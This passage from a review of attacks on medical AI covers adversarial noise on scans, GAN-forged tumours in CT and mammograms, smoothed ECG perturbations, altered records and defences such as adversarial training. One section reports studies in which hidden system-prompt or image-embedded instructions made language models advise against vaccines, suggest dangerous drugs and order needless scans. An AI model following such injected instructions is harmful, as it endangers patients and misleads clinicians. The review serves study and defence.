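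For their transfer attacks, Finlayson and colleagues trained a second network for each of their three tasks, computed the PGD perturbations on it and tested the altered images on the original network. Accuracy fell to 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin images. The skin model's accuracy overstates its robustness, because its AUROC fell to 0.071. Adversarial patches transferred better than PGD on two of the tasks, reducing accuracy to 9.7% on chest X-rays and 1.37% on skin images. One likely reason is that the search for a patch averages over many images and positions, so the result depends less on the particular network used.

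The conditions favored the attacker because the surrogate and target models had the same pretrained architecture and were trained on the same medical images. An outsider attacking a commercial product could not count on either advantage.

### How closely the surrogate must match

Bortsova and colleagues varied these conditions separately. They trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, 14 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays, and the spread of breast cancer in small images of lymph-node tissue. They used two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and started some networks from parameters learned on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and others from random numbers. They also split the training images into two halves with no patients in common, so that they could train a surrogate on either the same images as the target or images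 from different patients.

They first looked for a budget that transferred well without being obvious. Of the six values they tried, they chose ε = 0.02, the highest that still looked subtle on all three kinds of image, though the change was already faintly visible on X-rays. Since their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, this is about two and a half grey levels. The first authors judged visibility by eye, with structural similarity as a second measure, and they acknowledge that a blinded study with medical experts would be better. As a control, they shuffled each perturbation's pixels into random order, and the shuffled perturbations lowered AUROC by no more than 0.01 at this budget.

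The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over FGSM and PGD attacks and over the two architectures.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pretrained:** no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different architecture, same data | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Both from random starts:** no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
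| Same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different architecture, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Same architecture, separate data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architecture, separate data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

On retinal images, attacks built on a pretrained surrogate with the target's architecture did as much damage as white-box attacks. A surrogate with the same architecture but randomly initialized left the pretrained target at 0.80. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks resemble each other because they retain features learned from photographs, and that they retain more of these features where pretraining improves accuracy most. This fits the order of the results, since pretraining raised AUROC by 0.08 on retinal images, 0.03 on X-rays and zero on lymph node images. But under this explanation, pretraining should have had no effect on the lymph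 node attack, and it made that attack weaker.

Training the surrogate and target models on separate data also weakened the attack, most clearly on lymph nodes, where AUROC under attack rose from 0.41 to 0.67. On retinal images it rose from 0.44 to 0.56, and to 0.75 when the surrogate had only half as many training images. Bortsova and colleagues found that perturbations became visible before they transferred very well. They therefore doubt that medical models are especially easy for an outsider to attack, a conclusion Ma and colleagues had drawn from white-box experiments.

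### What secrecy can protect

Training on private images gives a company's model some protection from transfer attacks, but how much depends on how the company builds the model. The closest experiment to this situation trained the target models on a tenth of the images (about 3,900 in the retinal case) and the surrogate models on a separate half. The pretrained retinal model's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same architecture and to 0.45 when it didn't. The AUROC of the pretrained chest and lymph-node models fell much less, from 0.69 to 0.58 and from 0.79 to 0.73 respectively.

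The attack hardly changed the performance of randomly initialized target models. This means little for the retinal model, because its AUROC was only 0.61 before the attack. The lymph-node result is more encouraging, since that model's AUROC fell only from 0.81 to 0.78.

Private data alone did not protect a retinal model built on a public network. Real private data would probably help more than these figures suggest, because the two halves came from the same public collection, while a company's images would come from different cameras and patients. The study didn't test a pretrained model fine-tuned on a large private collection, which is what a well-funded vendor might sell.

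Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of security-critical systems to withhold the architecture, the starting parameters and details of the training data. They also suggest avoiding pretraining and standard architectures where this would not reduce performance much. They still recommend publishing how the system was evaluated and on what kind of data.

The results suggest that if the attacker used the wrong architecture, the pretrained retinal model's AUROC under attack would be 0.24 instead of zero, still too low to be useful to patients. The attacker might also guess the right architecture, since so few are in common use. Giving up pretraining would protect the model more, but it would lower its AUROC from 0.94 to 0.86, so every patient would get a less accurate model even if no attack ever happened.

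Secrecy also has drawbacks. Finlayson and colleagues expect most medical architectures to become public because peer review and publication matter so much in validating diagnostics. A hospital also needs to know what data a model was trained on to tell whether its own scanners and patients resemble that data, and whether the public images it uses for testing were part of it. For most clinical models, the case for disclosing the design seems stronger than the case for secrecy. The case for publishing the trained parameters is weaker, because few hospitals need them and publishing them makes a white-box attack possible.

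### Tumours added and removed

An adversarial example leaves the anatomy in the image intact, so a radiologist who reads the image independently should still reach the right diagnosis. A forger changes what the image shows, for example by adding a convincing tumour, so the model reports a tumour and the radiologist who checks the result agrees. The forger needs no surrogate model, because the same image should deceive any competent radiologist or model.

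Bortsova and colleagues considered forgery less likely than adversarial noise because they thought realistic forgeries were hard to produce and might require large training sets. But Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues had already automated the forgery of lung CT scans in *CT-GAN* (2019). They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images, a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other.

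The software chooses a place in the lung, cuts out a small block of the scan and blanks its centre. A generator fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue, and the software adds noise to match the rest of the scan before pasting the block back. The generator used to add nodules was trained on nodules 10 to 16 mm across, so it always adds a similar one. A second generator, used to remove tumours, was trained on tissue with only tiny benign nodules, so it replaces a tumour with something harmless. Both used a public set of 888 scans, and each took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card.

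Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could reach the scans. In a covert penetration test, they connected a device to a CT scanner in a working hospital, then intercepted and altered scans on the network. The company that supplied the archive software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its hospitals didn't encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

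Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that some were forged. The researchers had added tumours to 30 scans and removed them from another 30. The other 20 were genuine, ten with cancer and ten without. The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of the genuine scans. On the scans with added tumours, they diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings, and they thought a third of these tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. A screening model that had won a $1 million competition diagnosed cancer in all 30 of these scans.

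The figures for removed tumours are less consistent. Mirsky and colleagues write that the radiologists judged 94% of these patients healthy and that the model was wrong every time. In their detailed results, the radiologists judged the patient healthy in 81 of 90 readings (90%), and the model was wrong 26 times out of 30.

The researchers next told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still diagnosed cancer in 60% of the scans with added tumours and missed it in 87% of those with tumours removed. Each percentage is based on only 15 readings (three radiologists each read five scans), so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The radiologists also raised many false alarms and had little confidence in their answers. A removed tumour leaves nothing to inspect, which may explain why the warning helped less with those scans.

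A simpler forgery, in which the software pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, failed to fool one radiologist, who identified all ten but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. Mirsky and colleagues contrast this with CT-GAN's near-perfect success, but the comparison is unfair because CT-GAN achieved that rate with readers who suspected nothing, whereas this radiologist was looking for fakes.

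### Can training help readers?

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test with mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They trained a cancer classifier on images from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and used GANs to add cancerous tissue to negative images and remove it from positive ones. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.82 on the original test images and diagnosed 363 of 438 correctly. It misdiagnosed the forged versions of 251 of those 363 (69.1%). It was wrong on 42 of the 44 images with cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with cancer added.

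The classifier was fairly weak and recognised only 44 of the 74 real cancers. It separated forged cancers from forged negatives with an AUROC of 0.94, which was better than it did on the real images. The GANs may have made the signs of cancer clearer than they are in real patients.

Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged whether images were real or fake, without making a diagnosis. They first studied 100 mammograms they knew were genuine. Zhou and colleagues did not tell them that the second set was also all genuine, and three of the five judged at least 40% of those images fake. The main test had 436 images, half of them forged. Each reader then trained without a teacher or written guidance, comparing 100 genuine images with their forged versions and a third picture showing the difference. A final test used 440 new images.

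| Reader's experience | Fakes found: before, after training | Real images accepted: before, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training helped the four more experienced readers with little or no downside. Their results support this only for the reader with 12 years of experience. The reader with 13 years found more fakes but rejected about half of the genuine mammograms, which looks more like general suspicion than skill. On average, the five readers found 46% of the fakes before training and 49% after it, while their acceptance of genuine images fell from 83% to 78%. Better training might help more. The mammograms were also reduced to at most 1,728 × 1,408 pixels, so the readers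 had less detail than they would have in a clinic.

### Fakes made from a written request

Mirsky's and Zhou's groups had to train their own generators, but anyone can now ask a general-purpose AI model, in plain language, for a synthetic X-ray. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study of such images led by Mickael Tordjman. Seventeen radiologists from six countries first assessed images, half of them made with ChatGPT, without knowing the study's purpose. Only seven noticed that some were synthetic, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026).

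Once they knew, the radiologists told real from synthetic images with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% and did not depend on years of experience, although specialists in bones and joints did better than the others. On chest X-rays made by RoentGen, a model developed at Stanford, average accuracy was 70%. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* adds that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and synthetic images. They would therefore probably have reported a fake fracture as a real one.

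AI models did not reliably identify the fakes either. GPT-4o, which had made the ChatGPT images, classified 85% of the images correctly, and GPT-5 reached 83%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick scored below 60%. Tordjman described many of the fakes as too perfect, with overly smooth bones and overly symmetrical lungs, but images from newer generators may not have these features.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested two more recent models, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. They took the findings from 320 real radiology reports and asked each model to draw the disease, either from the text alone or by altering a normal X-ray of someone of similar age and the same sex. Four radiologists, judging the images one at a time, identified 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone but only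 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray. They identified the smallest share, 30.2%, when gpt-image-2 had altered a real X-ray.

Wang and colleagues note that people could alter their own normal X-ray to show disease and support an insurance claim. Finlayson and colleagues had argued that an insurer could catch a substituted image by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones, and that only an image altered with adversarial noise would pass. An edited copy of the claimant's own film might also pass, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

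Experts also struggled to tell generated brain scans from real ones, even though researchers had developed the generators for medical purposes rather than deception. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* (2026), two neuroradiologists labelled about 19% of the synthetic MRI images and about 17% of the real ones as synthetic, so they were essentially guessing. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (2025), 16 radiologists rated how real 180 images looked, and they scored the real ones only slightly higher than the generated ones.

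### The limits of a human check

All these tests contained far more fakes than a hospital would see. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 80% of the images were synthetic, and the radiologists found 45.0% of those while wrongly rejecting 7.6% of the real ones. If they performed equally well where one image in 1,000 is fake, then among 100,000 images they would catch 45 of the 100 fakes and reject about 7,600 real images, or roughly 170 false alarms for every fake caught. Readers who expected few fakes would presumably raise fewer alarms but miss more forgeries. Neither result would be good enough to serve as a department's main protection, whereas signing each image at the scanner would not depend on radiologists spotting fakes by eye.

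Having a real X-ray for comparison helps radiologists spot fakes. Wang and colleagues took the altered films that each radiologist had missed and showed them again beside a real X-ray with the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake in 79.1% of pairs for gpt-image-2 and 84.4% for the Gemini model. They knew that one image in each pair was fake, so guessing would have given 50%.

In practice, the natural comparison is with the patient's earlier scans. Zhou and colleagues point out that these, together with the clinical notes, would often expose an image that had been replaced entirely. They offer less protection against a small tumour forged in the patient's real scan, because the rest of the image still matches the record and screening is meant to find new tumours.

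## Attacks on heart tracings, patient records and language models

A small change to an image can be defined by limiting how much each pixel's value may change, because all pixels measure the same thing and people rarely notice a shift of one or two grey levels. This definition doesn't work for other clinical data. A heart tracing is a thin line, and a cardiologist can see that it has become jagged even if no point has moved far. An altered laboratory value has to be possible in a living patient and consistent with the patient's other results. A diagnosis code can't be changed slightly, because the next code on the list may be a different disease. In a clinical note, deleting the word "no" from "no chest pain" removes two letters and reverses the meaning, while a dozen misspellings may leave the meaning intact.

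*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, makes the same point about data in tables. Even a tiny numerical change can make a record implausible by breaking a rule that experts expect the data to follow. Researchers therefore need a test of plausibility as well as a limit on the size of the change, and a high success rate means little if that test is weak.

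### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage over time. Hospitals usually record it from 12 angles, called leads. Smartwatches and small implanted monitors use one lead and produce far more tracings than clinicians could read, so software often analyzes them first.

PGD works badly as a hidden attack on these tracings. It pushes each point up or down by the sign of the gradient, which leaves small square steps in the line that no heart produces. Han, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, solved this by smoothing the perturbation. Their preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), gives the method as

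$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \delta * K(s_i, \sigma_i)$$

Here $x$ is the original tracing, δ is the perturbation, and ∗ is convolution, which replaces each value of δ with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights in the kernel $K$ follow a bell curve of width σ across $s$ points. The researchers averaged the results of five kernels, from 5 to 19 points long.

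Averaging reduces rapid changes and keeps slow ones. If δ alternates between +10 and −10, an equal average over three points shrinks its size to about 3.3, whereas a steady stretch of +10 stays at 10. Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation could therefore erase the part that fooled the model. Han and colleagues instead included the smoothing in each PGD step, so that they optimized δ for its effect after averaging. They started from an ordinary PGD perturbation and took 40 further steps, keeping every value of δ between −10 and +10.

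The researchers attacked a 13-layer network that had won a 2017 competition for classifying single-lead recordings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm or noise. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The network was 88% accurate before the attack, which changed its diagnosis for 74% of the test tracings it had originally classified correctly. For atrial fibrillation, the researchers counted the attack as successful only if the diagnosis changed to "normal", the error most likely to leave a patient untreated.

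Two specialists then compared 250 altered tracings with their originals. On average, they judged that 246.5 of the 250 pairs belonged to the same class, so the attack had hardly changed what a clinician would diagnose. In a separate test, they tried to identify the altered tracing in each pair. They were right 95% of the time with ordinary PGD but only 62% of the time with the smoothed attack (guessing would give 50%). Han and colleagues call the smoothed tracings indistinguishable from the originals, which is slightly too strong, since the heart-rhythm specialist picked the right one in 65% of pairs. In practice, however, a clinician would not have the original for comparison.

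The researchers added random noise to one of the altered tracings and smoothed the result. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified every version. Tracings that fool the network are therefore not rare, and an attacker would not have to match an exact pattern, although the attack still required the network's parameters.

A smaller test in *ECGadv* (2019) supports the finding about clinicians. Cardiologists classified 12 original tracings and 36 altered versions in random order, and gave every altered tracing the same label as its original. Volunteers who compared altered tracings found the changes less noticeable when the attack limited roughness than when it limited the ordinary distance between the original and altered lines.

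Later researchers have looked for one pattern that works on many patients. Jia and Liao (2025) found in *SCAR* that limiting changes to about 10 microvolts was too strict for this, because heartbeats differ so much from person to person. Their smoothed pattern is visible but imitates features of a real heartbeat. It succeeded on 82.46% of tracings with the model used to compute it and 58.09% with a different network, compared with about 16% for an earlier method in transfer tests. Jia and Liao also suggest using such tracings to teach clinicians to recognise forgeries, so they evidently expect that trained readers can sometimes spot them. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) describes another way to keep a tracing plausible. A network compresses the ECG into a list of numbers, the attacker alters those numbers, and a second network turns them back into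 a tracing.

### Several networks in place of one

An ensemble is a group of networks whose answers are averaged. If an attack exploits patterns that one network uses, an ensemble whose members use different patterns should be harder to fool. However, networks trained separately on the same data tend to learn the same patterns.

In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2024) tried to make the networks in an ensemble learn different features. Their main method, decorrelation, adds a penalty during training whenever a linear formula can predict one network's internal features from another's. This penalty added about 10 minutes to a training time of nearly six hours per network. A second method gives each network different frequencies of the signal. They also tested ensembles with adversarial training, which trains the networks on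 attacked examples.

The table shows results on the competition data that Han and colleagues used. Wiedeman and Wang adapted Han and colleagues' smoothed attack to target all the networks at once. The last column combines cases where the ensemble was right and certain with cases where it was wrong but uncertain, averaged over all possible cut-offs for "certain".

| Ensemble | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, ε = 10 | Accuracy, ε = 50 | Certainty matched correctness, ε = 50 |
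|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 68.9% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| Decorrelated | 84.4% | 68.5% | 12.1% | 46.9% |
| Decorrelated, split frequencies | 85.6% | 67.1% | 3.9% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 79.5% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| Decorrelated, adversarial training | 80.1% | 77.4% | 62.4% | 59.8% |

At ε = 10, the limit in the original attack, even the ordinary ensemble lost only 15 points of accuracy. This suggests that the attack reversed about 18% of the ensemble's correct answers, compared with 74% for the single network. Decorrelation made no difference at this strength. At ε = 50, decorrelation raised accuracy from 3.3% to 12.1%, still far too low for clinical use, and adversarial training provided most of the protection. Clinicians had judged the smoothed tracings only at ε = 10, so an attack at ε = 50 might be easier to see.

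The ensemble that combined decorrelation with split frequencies was nearly always wrong at ε = 50, but its networks often disagreed, and software could send those tracings to a clinician. This disagreement is probably the study's most useful result, but it needs a harder test. The attacks worked by increasing the error in the diagnosis, and an attacker who knew that uncertain tracings went to a clinician would also try to make the networks agree on the wrong answer.

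On 12-lead tracings with nine possible diagnoses, decorrelation alone did not help. Under a moderate smoothed attack, accuracy was 7.5% for the ordinary ensemble and 6.9% for the decorrelated one. Adding adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 33.2% but cut accuracy on unaltered tracings from about 80% to 58%. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, propose training a model to rely on the waves of the heartbeat and ignore artefacts. They say this gives robustness without the delay of methods that run the model many times on each tracing.

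### Laboratory values and diagnosis codes

A tracing or X-ray altered with adversarial noise still shows a doctor the patient's real condition, but an altered laboratory result does not, because the doctor sees only the number. A false potassium value would mislead the doctor as well as the model, and a model that responded to it might be working correctly. Attacks on records are therefore closer to the forged CT scans than to adversarial noise, unless the change is too small to matter to a doctor.

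Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a model that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. They used MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, and took 19 measurements for each patient over 48 hours, 6 of them vital signs and 13 laboratory values. The model had an AUROC of 0.909. To turn a prediction of "alive" into "deceased", they looked for the altered record $X'$ that solves

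$$\min_{X'}\; \max\big(z_{\text{alive}}(X') - z_{\text{deceased}}(X'),\, 0\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |X'_{ij} - X_{ij}|$$

The scores $z$ are the model's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The first term is the score for "alive" minus the score for "deceased", and it reaches zero when the two are equal. The second term adds up all the changes to the record $X$, and a larger λ penalizes changes more heavily. This kind of penalty leaves most entries unchanged. Sun and colleagues wanted few changes because a small shift in every entry at once could amount to a new disease.

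The attack flipped the prediction for more than half the patients by changing about 3% of the entries, roughly 27 of 912. Each change was less than 0.15 on a scale where 0 is the lowest value in the data and 1 the highest. If sodium ranged from 125 to 145 mmol/L, each sodium value would change by less than 3 mmol/L. Changes to recent measurements generally had more effect than changes to older ones. Changing a prediction from "deceased" to "alive", the error that could hide a dying patient, was harder than the reverse.

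Sun and colleagues say that they set no strict limits on the attack, so some of the altered records might fail a simple consistency check. A chemical equation links blood acidity, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate, and changing only one of them produces results that cannot all be right. Carbon dioxide and bicarbonate ranked second and third among the measurements most sensitive to the attack, while acidity ranked twelfth. However, the study aimed to find out which measurements a hospital should take most care to get right, not to examine fraud.

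The smallest change to a record's diagnosis codes is to add, remove or replace a whole code. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) attacks models that rank patients by how soon they are likely to suffer an event such as death. An attacker could use this to move a less urgent patient ahead of a critical one in the queue for intensive care. The attack needs only the model's outputs. It scores each possible change by how much the change moves the prediction and how little it alters the record's overall meaning, then makes the best-scoring changes first.

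To replace or add a code, the method considers codes that are in the same branch of the official classification as an existing code and occur together with it often enough in real records. The second condition is needed because type 1 and type 2 diabetes, for example, are neighbours in the classification but almost never appear in the same record. This condition is sensible for adding a code but fits replacement less well, because the old code disappears and the new one only has to suit the rest of the record. *MedAttacker* (2021) also attacks diagnosis codes using only the model's outputs, first choosing which code to attack and then what to replace it with.

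Software that assigns ICD-9 codes to patient notes can be attacked by changing the wording of the notes. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (2020), the attack misspelt words that the model relied on, such as "hypertnesion" and "migranes", which a human coder would read easily. In one example, codes for diabetes and a urinary infection replaced two kidney disease codes in the model's top five, while heart failure and chronic lung disease stayed in the top five. Insurers pay according to these codes, so this attack has a more direct financial motive than most.

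### A questionnaire that chooses its own questions

Some systems question a patient, using each answer to choose the next question. Developers can train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results, here an accurate prediction after few questions. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, attacked a system that uses up to 50 items from an American health survey to predict whether a person will die within four years. The system had an AUROC of 0.86 and an accuracy of 89%. Only 4.5% of the people in the data died, so a program that always predicted survival would have been more accurate.

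Liu wrote 247 rules to keep the altered answers plausible. Some set limits, such as a maximum systolic blood pressure of 140 for people under 60. Others link answers, so a pregnant person must be a woman aged 15 to 50 and someone with diabetes must have raised glucose. When an attack broke a rule, a program looked for the nearest set of answers that obeyed it. The rules improve on a numerical limit alone, but some are crude. The blood pressure rule, for example, would reject many real patients with hypertension.

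Six white-box attacks, each run at seven budgets on 1,000 correctly classified people, had average success rates from 33.06% for FGSM to 64.70% for AutoAttack, which combines several methods. These averages are hard to interpret because Liu scaled the answers from −1 to 1 and used budgets from 0.1 to 2.0, and a budget of 2.0 allows any answer to become any other. Liu acknowledges that a person would easily notice the largest changes, such as an age of 20 becoming 60. Success at the smallest budget ranged from about 18% to 37%, which is a fairer estimate for a hidden attack, although that budget still lets a yes-or-no answer move by 5% of its range, which a real answer can't do.

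Liu also reports a 97.6% success rate in producing plausible examples. This figure counts 41 of the 42 combinations of attack and budget that passed the first check, not individual patients, so it doesn't show how many altered questionnaires a doctor would accept. Liu's conclusion that models of tabular data are more vulnerable than image models relies on a faulty comparison. Liu cites success rates of 15% to 25% from Finlayson and colleagues, but their white-box attacks made all three image classifiers wrong on every test image.

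### Instructions hidden from the user

A large language model generates a reply to input text, which in a clinical product usually includes standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), the doctor's question and often the patient's notes. The model processes all of this as one sequence and cannot reliably separate instructions it should follow from material it should only read. Prompt injection exploits this by placing the attacker's instructions somewhere in the sequence. The attacker needs no gradients or access to the model's parameters, and the added text can be as long as necessary if the user never sees it.

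Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested attacks by someone who controls the system prompt, as the maker of a third-party medical app would. They gave the models summaries of discharge notes from MIMIC-III and asked whether the patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order. The attack added instructions to argue against the vaccine, include a dangerous drug combination or order unnecessary tests. The rates below come from 200 notes. The study used another 1,000 for a separate experiment on poisoned training data. Each cell gives the share of patients before and after the attack.

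| Model | Vaccine recommended | Dangerous drugs recommended | CT ordered | MRI ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% → 4% | 0.5% → 81% | 49% → 90% | 25% → 89% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 88% → 6% | 1% → 61% | 64% → 90% | 30% → 94% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.5% → 2.5% | 3% → 86% | 80% → 98% | 36% → 96% |
| Llama-2 70B | 8% → 0.5% | 1.5% → 83% | 58% → 90% | 34% → 93% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 36% → 12% | 2.5% → 11% | 16% → 32% | 7% → 17% |

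The exact version of GPT-4 is uncertain. The article cites the April 2024 version, but an earlier preprint, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024), reports nearly identical rates for version 0613.

The attack worked because the models followed instructions. PMC-Llama, a model adapted to medical text, was the least affected, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to its poor ability to follow instructions, which would also make it a poor assistant. The models gave advice that could be dangerous for particular patients, such as ibuprofen for people with kidney disease or MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. They also gave plausible reasons for the bad advice, which makes it harder for a user to notice.

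The vaccine column shows that the models differed widely even without malicious instructions. For the same patients, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine to all of them and Llama-2 70B to 8%. A hospital choosing between these models would be making a large clinical decision, perhaps without knowing it.

The attack on GPT-4's vaccine advice became less effective when the researchers tested it on 200 published case summaries. The attack's instructions relied on the patient still being ill, but many of the cases ended with the patient treated and followed up. An attacker may therefore have to fit the instructions to the kind of notes the app receives.

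As a defence, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the prompts before the model answered. This reduced the attack's average success by 33 percentage points on GPT-4o but by only 6 on Llama-3.3. Their simpler advice is to let users see the whole prompt, which would expose an attack by the app's developer if someone read it.

Clusmann and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, hid written instructions in medical images, where human viewers would not readily notice them. They made 594 attacks on four models that accept both images and text: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. All four could be made to give harmful output. An attacker using this method doesn't need to control the app, only to get an image into the record that the model will read.

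These two studies tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so their rates are not estimates for the systems of 2026. But there is little reason to assume that newer models are safer. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.3 was more susceptible than the Llama-2 models, and GPT-4o recommended the dangerous drugs less often than GPT-4 but ordered more of the unnecessary tests.

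## Defences against altered inputs

A hospital or vendor can make a model less sensitive to small changes in its inputs, or it can check each input for tampering before anyone acts on the result. Most research on both approaches concerns images. Testing is the difficult part, because a defence may stop every attack its designers tried and still fail against an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account.

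### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while it is learning and trains it to give the correct answer anyway. The objective combines the attacker's problem with the developer's:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The "max" term is the attack on the current model, as before. The "min" term is the search for parameters θ that keep the average loss over the training images low despite that attack.

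Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with PGD. For each batch of images, the program:

1. runs PGD against the current parameters to make an altered version of every image;
2. computes the loss on the altered images, using the original correct labels;
3. moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, because each update needs ten gradient calculations to generate the attack and one more to adjust the model.

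The training program has to make new attacks for every batch because the network's weak points change as its parameters change. Balli and colleagues first retrained their network, which rates the quality of CT scans, on altered images made with its previous version. This takes less computation, but several rounds of it did not make the network more robust. They then generated the attacks during training and gave equal weight to the losses on altered and unaltered images.

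Adversarial training worked much better. Training the network against attacks on its ratings reduced the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack from 52% to 7%. The rate was 13% when the training also included attacks on the position of the cylinder in the scan. The network performed as well as before on unaltered scans. FGSM almost never succeeded at perturbation budgets up to 0.01, but at about 0.1 it still changed roughly 60% of the ratings.

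The fall to 7% may overstate the improvement. A Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget, so it should be able to fool almost any undefended network, yet here it failed about half the time. It may have failed so often because the network produces a single score, which the researchers had to convert into four artificial class scores. Adversarial training could have made the attack's search harder without removing all the small changes that fool the network. The task was also simple, since each scan showed a plastic block with at most one cylinder, in one of five sizes and two contrasts.

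### A benchmark on patient images

Dong and colleagues tested adversarial training on retinal photographs, skin images and chest X-rays. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, against PGD with a budget of 8/255. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, except in the chest X-ray rows, which show AUROC under PGD.

| Task | Training | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
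| Retina, two classes | Ordinary | 71.3% | 12.8% | 0% |
| | Adversarial | 58.8% | 57.5% | 42.1% |
| Retina, four classes | Ordinary | 50.0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| | Adversarial | 46.7% | 45.8% | 28.3% |
| Skin, two classes | Ordinary | 64.9% | 36.9% | 1.6% |
| | Adversarial | 61.2% | 57.9% | 34.8% |
| Skin, three classes | Ordinary | 60.0% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| | Adversarial | 52.0% | 47.9% | 20.9% |
| Chest X-ray, 14 findings (AUROC) | Ordinary | 0.710 | 0.233 | 0.117 |
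| | Adversarial | 0.714 | 0.671 | 0.355 |

Adversarial training clearly helps against the smallest attack, one grey level in size. That attack lowered the two-class retinal model's accuracy by only 1.3 points after adversarial training, compared with 58.5 points after ordinary training.

The results at eight grey levels are much less useful than they look. Under attack, the adversarially trained models scored 42.1% and 34.8% on the two-class tasks, which is worse than a program that always gives the more common answer. That program is right at least half the time, and no attack can change its answer. On chest X-rays, the AUROC of 0.355 is also worse than guessing.

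Accuracy without an attack matters too. On the two-class retinal task, MART, a variant of adversarial training, had an accuracy of 55.0% without an attack and 49.2% under an attack of eight grey levels. A model can be this stable because its predictions hardly depend on the image.

Dong and colleagues call the loss of accuracy on unaltered images slight, but on the two-class retinal task it was 12.5 points, or 30 more errors among 240 test images. The models were also weak to begin with. Trained on only 960 photographs, they reached 71.3% accuracy on the retinal task, whereas Finlayson and colleagues' retinal classifier reached 91%. The benchmark compares defences fairly, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a good clinical model would lose.

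Adversarial training did better against attackers without the model's parameters. Dong and colleagues used PGD on a surrogate with a different architecture, MobileNetV2, to alter images by up to eight grey levels per pixel. The accuracy of the ordinary two-class retinal model fell to 10.4%, compared with 55.8% for the adversarially trained one. On the two-class skin task, the figures were 21.2% and 58.1%. A surrogate more like the target model would presumably reduce accuracy further, but these results are probably the best argument for adversarial training if a vendor keeps its parameters private.

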